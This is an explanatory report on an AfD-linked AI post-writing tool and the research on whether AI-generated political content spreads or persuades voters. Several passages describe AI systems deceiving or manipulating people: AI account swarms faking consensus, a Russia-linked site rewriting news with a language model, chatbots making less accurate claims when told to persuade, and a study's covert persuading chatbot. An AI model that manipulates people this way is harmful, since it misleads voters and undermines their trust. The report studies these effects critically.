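Some groups then grew rapidly. One named after Siegmund and the AfD in Saxony-Anhalt went from 32,838 members in late July to about 76,400 on 19 September. A group called "Alice Weidel", which a different page administers, went from 4,290 to about 183,400. In that group and at least two of the original 21, Mimikama found frequent posts by a page called "German News Hub". A typical post was a loaded question about migration, Islam or Ukraine, with an invitation to answer yes or no. Facebook lists Pakistan and the United Kingdom as the main locations of the people who run the page, which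 was called "kian.mei" until late August.

Mimikama says publicly visible information can't establish who controls the groups, and it warns against treating them as proof of a campaign by the AfD or Russia. Money is another possible motive, since a large Facebook audience can bring in advertising income or attract a buyer. The page that runs the big Weidel group also administers groups about Sahra Wagenknecht, a left-wing rival, and about subjects outside politics, which fits a business better than a party operation. Mimikama's October follow-up, *Facebook* (Wannenmacher, 2026), describes a network in Georgia that supplies likes, which is a further reason to distrust visible approval.

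These groups resemble one thing critics fear from Alternita, a steady flow of provocative posts from accounts that hide who runs them. But the groups' yes-or-no questions about Islam don't require sophisticated software to write, and as far as anyone knows, their operators posted them without access to Alternita.

AI pictures are hard to count, as a case from September shows. A photograph circulated of a motorway bridge hung with AfD flags, and within hours people had declared it an AI picture and a montage from 2025. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Weidel-Foto von der A20*, used video of the event to show that the photograph was real. Opponents who expect the AfD to use AI will sometimes mistake real photographs for AI pictures, and a careless count would include those mistakes.

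The opposite case came in October, after a brawl at a party in Beicha, in Saxony, left ten people injured. An AfD post blamed a "migrant mob" and illustrated the claim with an AI picture. In *Beicha*, Spiess (2026) compared the post with what the police had confirmed and concluded that it dramatised a real event misleadingly. Alternita does something similar when it turns a news report uploaded by a user into a sharper post with a graphic. But Höcke also did this in January 2025, so the resemblance isn't evidence of which tool made the picture.

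### What other parties do

The AfD posted more AI pictures on Instagram before the 2025 election than all the other accounts in Geise's study together.

| Account | AI-made images, 12 January to 23 February 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| AfD | 39 |
| Jusos, the Social Democrats' youth organisation | 13 |
| CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party | 8 |
| BSW, Sahra Wagenknecht's party | 3 |
| Linksjugend, the Left's youth organisation | 2 |
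| Other party accounts | 3 |

The Jusos illustrated a promise of punctual public transport everywhere with an AI image in which a bench changes from yellow plastic to brown wood halfway along. The CSU's pictures were mostly about the economy and domestic security, and one relied on a negative stereotype. The comparison covers only official accounts, not those of individual politicians. Its list of youth organisations omits the AfD's, which may have lowered the AfD's total.

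These numbers partly support Geise's argument that far-right parties have fewer scruples about such methods. The AfD used AI more, but the other parties were no better at disclosing it. In December 2024 the Social Democrats, CDU, CSU, Greens, Free Democrats and Left had signed a campaign fairness agreement that included a promise to be open about their use of AI. The AfD and the BSW did not sign. The CSU then published its eight pictures without a label, so the agreement evidently restrained the parties less than its text suggests. It may have done more to stop them from faking statements by their opponents. The Brandenburg AfD, whose party had not signed, posted a crude video in which an AI version of Merz boasts that the CDU "invented illegal mass immigration".

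Other parties also have AI writing tools. The Greens have the Grünerator, which drafts social media posts, press releases and motions, and makes graphics in the party's design. Volunteers close to the party built it, whereas a company tied to the AfD's leadership built Alternita. In the United States, the Democratic Party was testing AI drafts of fundraising emails by early 2023, and a company called Quiller sells a writing tool to Democratic campaigns.

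An obvious comparison would be to give the Grünerator the same requests that Correctiv used in its tests. If its output were much milder than Alternita's, that would suggest that the instructions that the AfD's firm wrote explain the difference.

### The September elections

The AfD won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026 and narrowly missed an absolute majority, according to the preliminary count in n-tv's *Vorläufiges Ergebnis* (2026). It had won 20.8% there in 2021. Two weeks later the party won 32 seats in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's parliament, according to Köpsell's *So völkisch sind die neuen AfD-Abgeordneten in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern* (2026). It had won 14 there five years earlier.

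Most of the AfD's rise came before the propaganda tool Alternita became public, two months before these results. An Infratest dimap poll already had the party at 39% in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2025, ten months before Correctiv's report. Alternita may have been in use by then, since nobody outside the party knows when members first got access, but it is unlikely to have lifted the party from 21% to 39% without anyone noticing it.

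The remaining five points could have many other causes. Polls can be off by several points, and ordinary campaigning changes minds. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Vorläufiges Endergebnis* (2026) describes voters as punishing the CDU, which had led the state's government since 2002. Voters who were tired of the CDU could have turned to the AfD, the largest opposition party, without the influence of AI-made posts. Online success also doesn't always bring votes. Before the 2021 federal election, the AfD was far more visible than its rivals on Facebook, but it won 10.4% of the vote and lost eleven seats.

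No post is known to have come from Alternita. Correctiv's claim about Weidel's channels comes closest to showing such a link, but neither its announcement nor The Irish Times ties the software to a particular post. The AI pictures that researchers and fact-checkers have found could have come from Alternita, an agency or a volunteer with a subscription to an image generator. The AI Act's requirement for hidden marks has applied to existing tools only since 2 December, too late to help with anything published during the campaign.

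Researchers could better test Alternita's effect on the AfD's vote if they had a list of the branches that used it and the dates they started. They could then compare how the vote changed in those districts and in similar ones without the tool. They would still have to account for energetic branches being the most likely both to try new software and to knock on doors.

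## Do provocative posts spread further, and could AI multiply them?

Angry political posts often draw more reactions than mild ones, so networks that rank posts by expected reactions can show them to more people. The best evidence comes from Twitter (now X), whose ranking system in early 2023 showed users angrier posts than a chronological feed would have. AI makes it easy to produce such posts in bulk. It is much less certain that posting more brings a party more readers, because people see only a tiny share of all posts.

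### How ranking can reward anger

Suppose a local AfD branch uses Alternita to write two posts about a planned asylum shelter. One announces a public meeting, and the other accuses the mayor of betraying the town. The announcement gets a few likes, while the accusation gets angry emojis from supporters and long replies from people furious with the branch.

A ranking system determines which posts each user sees first. In April 2023 Twitter's system did this by predicting ten types of reaction, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Early reactions to the accusation lead such a system to predict more of them, so it shows the post to more people, some of whom also react. An objection can help the post as much as praise, although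 networks can also count blocks and reports against it. TikTok's system reportedly predicted viewing time in 2021, so someone disgusted by a video could help it spread just by watching to the end.

The volunteer then compares the two results and asks for another accusation next week. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied this kind of learning in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who got more likes and retweets for outrage tended to express more of it afterwards. The tweets show only a correlation, but two small experiments in which the researchers controlled the feedback had similar results. An Alternita user can also ask for sharper wording, which most people would otherwise have to learn to write themselves.

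How far a provocative post spreads depends on the network's ranking formula, so a style that does well now may do badly after the formula changes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), a Washington Post report on leaked Facebook documents, describes how Facebook began in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2020 it cut the value of the angry face to zero. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

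### Moral words and attacks on opponents

Brady, Wills and colleagues started much of this research with *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017). They examined about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate" and "blame". Each such word was associated with about 20% more retweets. The effect multiplies, so a tweet with three such words would get about 1.73 times as many retweets as one with none (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2).

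Researchers disagreed about how far to trust that result. In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021), Burton, Cruz and Hahn compared the 2017 model with a deliberately meaningless one that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. The 2017 model predicted retweets no better. Brady and Van Bavel, two of the original researchers, responded with a replication whose analysis they had fixed in advance. When they pooled it with earlier studies, they still found a positive average effect, but a smaller one.

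Attacks on the other side may help posts spread more than emotional words do. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021). Each additional word about the opposing party or ideology was associated with about 67% more sharing, a stronger link than for moral-emotional words. Yu, Wojcieszak and Casas later found that American politicians mostly praised their own party in tweets, but ordinary users engaged more with hostility towards the other party.

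Apart from the two small experiments on outrage, all these results are correlations. Milli and colleagues point out that the earlier studies did not account for whom people choose to follow. Someone who follows people who post angrily will see and share angry posts even without a ranking system. Angry posts also tend to follow dramatic events, and a calm post about a stabbing might spread widely too.

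### What the ranking system adds

Milli and colleagues collected two lists of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023 to separate the ranking system's choices from the users' own. One list contained the first ten tweets Twitter's system would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

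The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations, or about 77% by the same rough conversion. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the tweets separately, with broadly similar results.

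When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones shown, users rated the political tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm lower than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. A party that judges its posts by reactions can therefore conclude that its readers want more anger, even though many of them would say they want less.

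Milli and colleagues compared two lists for the same person at the same moment, rather than randomly assigning people to different feeds. Their study is therefore good evidence of what the system selected, but it can't show how months of such a feed affect people. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

On Facebook, a randomized experiment gave more mixed results. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The Facebook users saw less uncivil content, which fits the Twitter result, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's usual ranking evidently promoted incivility but held back politics,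 so it could have both helped and hurt a provocative party post.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X, randomly assigning about 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The ranked feed increased engagement and showed users more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional news outlets. This doesn't establish that the AfD has the same advantage. DFRLab looked for systematic favouring of the party on X before the 2025 election and found no sign of it.

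Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran another experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in revised form in November 2025. They re-sorted people's feeds with a browser extension instead of switching the ranking on or off. The experiment ran for a week in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party's supporters and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Before the re-sorting, about a third of the political posts in people's feeds were hostile by this measure, or roughly a tenth of all the posts they saw.

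Some participants saw 91% fewer hostile posts than a control group, while others saw 23% more. Participants were assigned to feeds at random, so the study can show cause and effect. Extra hostile posts made people about 5 points angrier on a 100-point scale while they scrolled, and made them feel about 2.5 points less warm towards the other party. Fewer hostile posts had roughly the opposite effects. The change in anger had faded by the survey after the experiment.

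Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. Participants who saw extra hostile posts had a repost rate of 1.07%, against 0.52% in their control group, but reposts are so rare that chance could explain the gap. Piccardi and colleagues expect any real effect to be small. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

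This finding and the Twitter audit's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Every post in a ranked feed has already been selected as likely to draw reactions. A moderate post may be selected because it is unusually funny or newsworthy, and an angry one because it is angry. The two could then draw similar numbers of reactions, even though anger made the angry post more likely to be selected.

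None of these experiments tested German posts or AI-written posts for a political party, and X has reworked how it ranks posts since 2023. The evidence makes it plausible that Alternita's sharper drafts spread further than its mild ones, but doesn't reliably show by how much.

### One post per second

A tool can also increase the number of posts. Markus Beckedahl raised this concern when he warned that Alternita could become the "command center of a bot army". At the rate he named, 86,400 posts a day, such an army would publish about 2.6 million posts in a 30-day month, far more than the party's known output.

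| Quantity of posts | Time needed at one post per second |
| --- | --- |
| The AfD accounts' AI posts in October 2024 (52) | 52 seconds |
| Posts that an average participant in the 2024 X experiment saw in a day (158) | Under 3 minutes |
| Posts by 957 AfD Facebook accounts, December 2024 to mid-February 2025 (about 53,000) | About 15 hours |

Nothing in Ellerton's description of the tests suggests that the software published posts by itself, replied to voters or ran accounts for invented people. Even if it can publish to the Alice Weidel channels that Correctiv mentions, automatic posting to a well-known politician's own accounts would be very different from running large numbers of fake ones.

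With a drafting aid, an AfD member still picks the subject, reads the draft and decides whether to post it, on an account whose followers usually know who runs it. The number of posts depends on how many members take part and how much time they have. With automated accounts, software makes these decisions, and the operators can add accounts without finding more volunteers. Readers may think they are hearing from hundreds of citizens when a single organisation runs all the accounts.

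Real supporters can produce large numbers of posts too. VSquare, an investigative outlet covering central Europe, describes an AfD support channel on the chat service Discord where activists could download finished videos and publish them. Participants could win a T-shirt signed by Weidel. If 10,000 supporters each posted nine times a day, they would exceed Beckedahl's rate without bots. Alternita would suit such a campaign better than a folder of finished videos, because each supporter could publish a different text.

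That variety would also make a campaign harder to recognise. If hundreds of accounts publish the same sentence, anyone can find them with a search. If a language model rewrites the message for each account, researchers have to look for similar timing, subjects or links instead. Disguised accounts need to hide such patterns, unlike members who post openly under the party's name.

### Evidence from AI propaganda

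Outside Germany, people have already used AI to increase the output of a political operation. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other publications with a political slant. The site accidentally left some of its instructions to the model in the published text.

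After it adopted AI, DCWeekly published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Because this compares only one site before and after the change, something else that happened at the same time, such as an increase in money or staff, could explain part of the increase. But the leaked instructions show that the operators were using AI to do the rewriting, so AI is the most likely main cause. Correctiv's reporters used Alternita in a similar way when they uploaded news articles and got party posts back.

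Publishing more articles did not necessarily bring DCWeekly more readers. Its best-known success was a false story in November 2023 claiming that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two luxury yachts with American aid. The story reached a large audience after American politicians repeated it. The site's many rewritten articles probably helped by making it look like a working newspaper, but they did not attract that audience.

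In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Older bots mostly repeated fixed messages, whereas a swarm could hold different conversations in many communities at once while pursuing the same aim.

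They mainly fear false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm could make a fringe position look normal without winning an argument. Schroeder and colleagues call for continuous monitoring for suspicious coordination, better ways to show that an account belongs to a person, and an independent observatory that shares evidence about such operations. Their article is a forecast based on existing technology and earlier research, and it doesn't measure how many swarms exist or how well they work.

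Some real networks have some of these features. Alethea, a company that sells services for detecting online manipulation, describes a Politico report on more than 1,300 AI-assisted accounts on X that promoted narratives favourable to Donald Trump and attacked his opponents. Each account in a network of that size would need to post about 66 times a day to reach Beckedahl's rate. Euronews reported in September that AI-generated "experts" front a large network of German-language political videos (*AI-generated 'experts' front German-language political video network*, 2026). No published evidence connects Alternita to either network.

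### More posts and the same number of readers

Many researchers doubt that the supply of content matters much. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that the internet already holds far more false content than people consume, and that demand limits how much they consume. The economist Herbert Simon made the general point in 1971, when he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". On this view, most posts made with Alternita would get few readers.

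The numbers give this argument considerable support. An average participant in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues saw 158 posts a day on X, and half saw 94 or fewer. At the average rate, someone would need about a year and a half to see one day's output of Beckedahl's bot army, even if they saw nothing else. If the AfD published ten times as many posts, the additional posts would compete with the party's other posts and everyone else's for the same followers' attention.

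Elon Musk's endorsement of the AfD sent views of its politicians' posts on X soaring, even though they were posting less. His interventions also raised the party's visibility in media beyond X, according to *Flood the Zone with Shit*, an article from Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg.

Still, the argument from scarce attention doesn't account for how unevenly posts on social networks receive it. Most go almost unnoticed and a few reach huge audiences, so each extra post is another chance to reach one. Of the AfD Facebook posts that Democracy Reporting International could download, about one in 212 drew more than 20,000 reactions. If every post had that chance, a branch publishing ten posts a month would wait 21 months on average for one to draw that many, while a branch publishing 100 would wait about two.

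Weidel's posts had a far better chance of passing 20,000 reactions than those of a branch with 300 followers. Alternita can help that branch publish more posts, but it can't give each one the same chance as Weidel's. Posting more would help most if the branch also learned from the results and changed its next posts. Software could speed up that learning by comparing the reactions to different drafts, although there is no report that Alternita does so.

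Posting more can also increase a party's reach where few other sources compete for attention. A small town may have one Facebook group and no local newspaper, so a party branch that starts posting twice a day could become one of the main sources its residents see. In such a town, a shortage of volunteers who can write would have limited the party's reach, and AI-generated drafts would remove that limit. This effect is more modest than that of a bot army, but it matches what the platform advertises.

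Other people have a financial reason to mass-produce posts. apabiz (2026), a Berlin archive that documents the far right, writes that platforms' payment schemes favour "content farms", which produce large numbers of emotional posts on the same pattern. Some have spread fake pictures of concentration camps for clicks. Content farms have very low costs, so they can cover them even when most of their posts fail.

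The argument from scarce attention is weakest for fake accounts, because ranking systems can't measure attention directly. They estimate it from likes, replies and viewing time, and automated accounts can produce some of those signals. A few hundred fake replies to a branch's post might cause the system to show it to real people. The ranking experiments suggest why this could work, but none of them tested it. Social networks also look for coordinated reactions and can discount them or delete the accounts, so adding more fake accounts may also make an operation easier to detect.

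## Can posts written by AI change opinions or votes?

A short AI-written argument can move people's agreement with a policy by roughly two to ten points on a 100-point scale, at least for the few minutes after they read it. The shift is probably much smaller outside a survey, where people can scroll past. Researchers have mostly tested calm arguments on American and British participants, so angry posts may affect German voters differently.

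### Agreement, hostility and votes

A German who reads Alternita's call for "comprehensive remigration" might come to agree with it, grow more hostile towards immigrants, or decide to vote for the AfD. Each of these changes can happen without the others. A Christian Democrat may come to agree with the demand and still vote CDU, and a loyal AfD voter may grow more hostile towards immigrants without the party gaining a vote.

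Feelings can also change while opinions stay the same. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave some people in online political arguments an AI assistant that suggested changes to their messages. Both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views in public, but their policy positions didn't change. A provocative post could worsen feelings without changing anyone's opinion. The experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts made supporters of the two American parties feel colder towards each other. The effect may be different for hostility towards immigrants or gay people, the groups at issue in Correctiv's tests.

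Effects on votes are harder to study than effects on opinions, because the ballot is secret and voters come across many messages before election day. Researchers usually ask people which policy or candidate they prefer, but people may not vote in line with their answers.

### Experiments with a single message

The closest match to an Alternita post in the research is a short text that people read once. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Some participants read a message of about 200 words that GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 had written in support of a policy. A comparison group read a neutral text, such as one on the history of skiing. All participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

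Compared with the neutral text, the AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. The gain was just over 3 points in the third experiment, which covered four policies, including a carbon tax. Participants rated the policies again right after reading, so the results don't show how long the change lasted.

Messages written by ordinary people were about as persuasive as the AI's, although the human writers could win $100 for the most persuasive text. This suggests that a tool like Alternita mainly saves its users work. Another group read AI messages that people had picked from five drafts, much as a party member might choose the best of several Alternita posts. Picking the messages this way added less than a point, a difference that could be due to chance.

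Readers judged the writers of the AI messages to be more logical and less angry than the human writers. Bai and colleagues found some evidence that the calmer tone helped, but it is weak because they didn't vary the tone separately. If the calmer tone does help, an Alternita user who keeps asking for sharper wording could be removing part of what makes AI text persuasive.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, run in the spring of 2024. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American issues, including tighter border controls, and recruited 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved agreement by 5.8 points (margin of error 4.1 to 7.5) compared with a group that read no message. The researchers chose issues on which earlier work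 had shown that people could be persuaded, which may be one reason the effect was larger than in Bai's experiments. This study, too, measured opinions only once after the message.

Some small models that anyone can download persuaded people about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were then among the most capable models available. Alternita's posts might therefore remain as convincing even if it lost its American suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a model ten times larger than their biggest would be less than one point more persuasive. That estimate considers only size, and newer training methods may have made models more persuasive.

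The share of emotional or moral words in a message didn't reliably predict how persuasive it was. Such words are associated with more retweets, so wording that helps a post spread may do nothing to convince the people it reaches. The only clear predictor the researchers measured was whether the text was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the intended side, and current models rarely fail at this.

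### Conversations with chatbots

Some of the most alarming results about AI persuasion come from conversations, which Alternita is not reported to offer voters. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% (2.9 points) more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52% (3.6 points). A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

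*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or personally tailored messages over a generic one. The British study had far more participants and could detect smaller differences, so conversation probably does help, but a plain message achieves a good part of the effect.

The models in the British study were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, but this instruction also made them less accurate. With it, 62% of the checkable claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Explicitly telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. An eighty-word post has little room for claims, but a member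 who asks Alternita for more supporting facts will have more claims to check.

Also in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. More than 2,000 American adults rated the candidates before and after. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift in ratings was "on the order of a couple of percentage points". That is smaller than most of the policy effects in the *Science* study, as expected when voters already know the candidates well. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less.

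*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, highlights that the chatbots gave less reliable facts when arguing for right-wing positions. This is relevant to Alternita, which writes for the AfD, but it doesn't show that Alternita's posts contain more errors than other parties' AI texts. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in an actual campaign is uncertain.

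Models have kept improving at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. But a campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's networks and offered people a dollar to use it. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. A post persuades each reader less than a conversation would, but people can see it without first agreeing to take part.

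### Whether an AI label would make a difference

Critics complain that Alternita's posts appear without an AI label. The best available evidence suggests that adding one would barely change how persuasive the text is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people read AI-written policy messages. Some were told that AI had written them, some that a human had, and the rest were told nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they intended to share it.

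Chen and colleagues got the same result for conversations, where a chatbot that introduced itself as AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. But the research survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites work in which a label made AI-written arguments less persuasive.

Political bias may put people off more than AI does. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had people discuss economic misconceptions with ChatGPT and found that it persuaded them less when it seemed politically biased. If readers treat posts the same way, the AfD logo on an Alternita post is a stronger warning than an AI label would be. Readers do not get that warning when a member publishes the text from a private account without mentioning the party.

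An AI label on a realistic picture of a crowd at a station may change what readers believe about the world, because they learn that the scene never happened. A label on a text only shows who wrote it and leaves the argument unchanged. Gallegos and colleagues tested only text, so their result is no reason to drop the labels that the AI Act requires on realistic AI pictures. Labels would also help researchers count AI posts, even if readers ignored them.

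### From surveys to everyday use

Survey participants read a message because they are paid to. The best measure of how much this inflates the results comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for ordinary tasks. For some participants, it quietly argued against their view on a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

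After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about one percentage point, a change within the margin of error. Among other participants, a single conversation in which the AI openly argued against their view moved support by 21 points.

Four in ten participants in the hidden-persuasion group never received an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage discussion of it. The opinions of those who did changed little, perhaps because the chatbot mentioned basic income only in passing. People in the hidden-persuasion group still rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

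An Alternita post argues openly, like the single conversation, but like the passing mentions, it is short and appears alongside what the reader came for. Its true effect could therefore be well below the survey figures but still larger than one point in eight weeks.

Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an effect measured in a survey would remain in an actual campaign. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The question was about YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. People can ignore a Facebook post more easily, so 14% may be too high for Facebook posts.

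### An estimate for one post

Suppose AfD branches use Alternita to write a post arguing for stricter border controls and publish it a month before an election in a state with two million voters. If 10% of voters see it, it reaches 200,000 people. Many of them follow the AfD and already agree, and others would reject anything from the party. If 30% are as open to the argument as the participants in a survey, that leaves 60,000.

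In the single-message experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions shifted by an average of 5.8 points. If we simplify this to 5.8 people in every 100 changing their view, about 3,500 of the 60,000 would do so. Multiplying that by the experts' median of 14% leaves about 490. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in the British conversations, just under 200 people would still hold the new view on election day.

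| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in a survey | 1.8 points | 5.8 points | 9.7 points |
| Part of the shift that survives outside a survey | 1% | 14% | 60% |
| Part left on election day | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Voters who see the post | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Viewers open to persuasion | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| People with a changed view, out of two million | Fewer than one | Just under 200 | About 29,000 |

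The three survey shifts come from experiments, and the figures in the second row are the experts' guesses. The shares of voters who see the post and are open to it are invented. The high case also assumes that people see the post so close to the vote that its effect doesn't fade. It is very unlikely that half of a state's voters would see one local post, so the high figure is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

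The estimate depends more on how many voters see the post than on how much it shifts their views. Starting from the middle case, raising the share of voters who see it from 1% to 50% raises the result from about 20 people to 970. Using the lowest and highest survey shifts instead changes the result only from about 60 to 330. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Whether Alice Weidel publishes an Alternita draft would therefore matter more than how well the model wrote it.

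Uncertainty about reach also affects estimates that work backwards from a known result. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of how politicians assign blame, estimates that such rhetoric persuaded 0.94% of its audience to donate money if everyone who could have encountered it did, and about 9.45% if only a tenth did.

The figures in the table concern opinions on one policy, and fewer people would switch parties over it. If one in ten of those who changed their opinion did, the AfD would gain about 19 votes in the middle case and about 2,900 in the high case. A few thousand votes could matter in a result as close as Saxony-Anhalt's, where the party narrowly missed an absolute majority. But a single post would gain that many only if nearly every assumption were at its most favourable.

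### Effects that surveys can miss

Parties publish many posts, but most experiments test only one message. The estimated effect can't simply be multiplied by the number of posts, because the same followers see many of them and the most persuadable may change their minds early. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that the effect of a short article or video clip from partisan media can last up to a week. They also calculated that testing whether the effects of repeated exposure add up would take an unrealistic number of participants. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose habits led to more than twice as many persuasive exchanges were no more persuaded than the rest. But those exchanges were rare for everyone, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of seeing an AfD post every day.

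A post can also help a party by getting people who already agree with it to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

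The extra petition signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while changes of opinion came mainly from those who didn't. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Judging a campaign tool by opinion shifts alone is therefore risky. An angry Alternita post might convince no one and still get AfD supporters to attend a meeting or vote. But the petition results came from conversations of about seven minutes, and signing takes little effort, so a post would probably have a weaker effect.

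Survey experiments are least suited to detecting changes in what people feel free to say in public. They compare people who saw a message with people who didn't. If years of posts make "remigration" an ordinary word in German politics, both groups will hear it from neighbours, journalists and rival parties. The difference between the groups could then be close to zero even if the posts had changed what people across the country feel free to say.

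Other parties' language offers some evidence of such a change. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (Saleth, 2026) used parliamentary speeches and Twitter posts to measure how far politicians appealed to evidence or to intuition. The AfD entered the Bundestag in 2017, years before Alternita became known, so AI-written posts can't have started the shift. The timing also doesn't prove that the AfD caused it, since the spread of social media and arguments over migration could have pushed all parties in the same direction.
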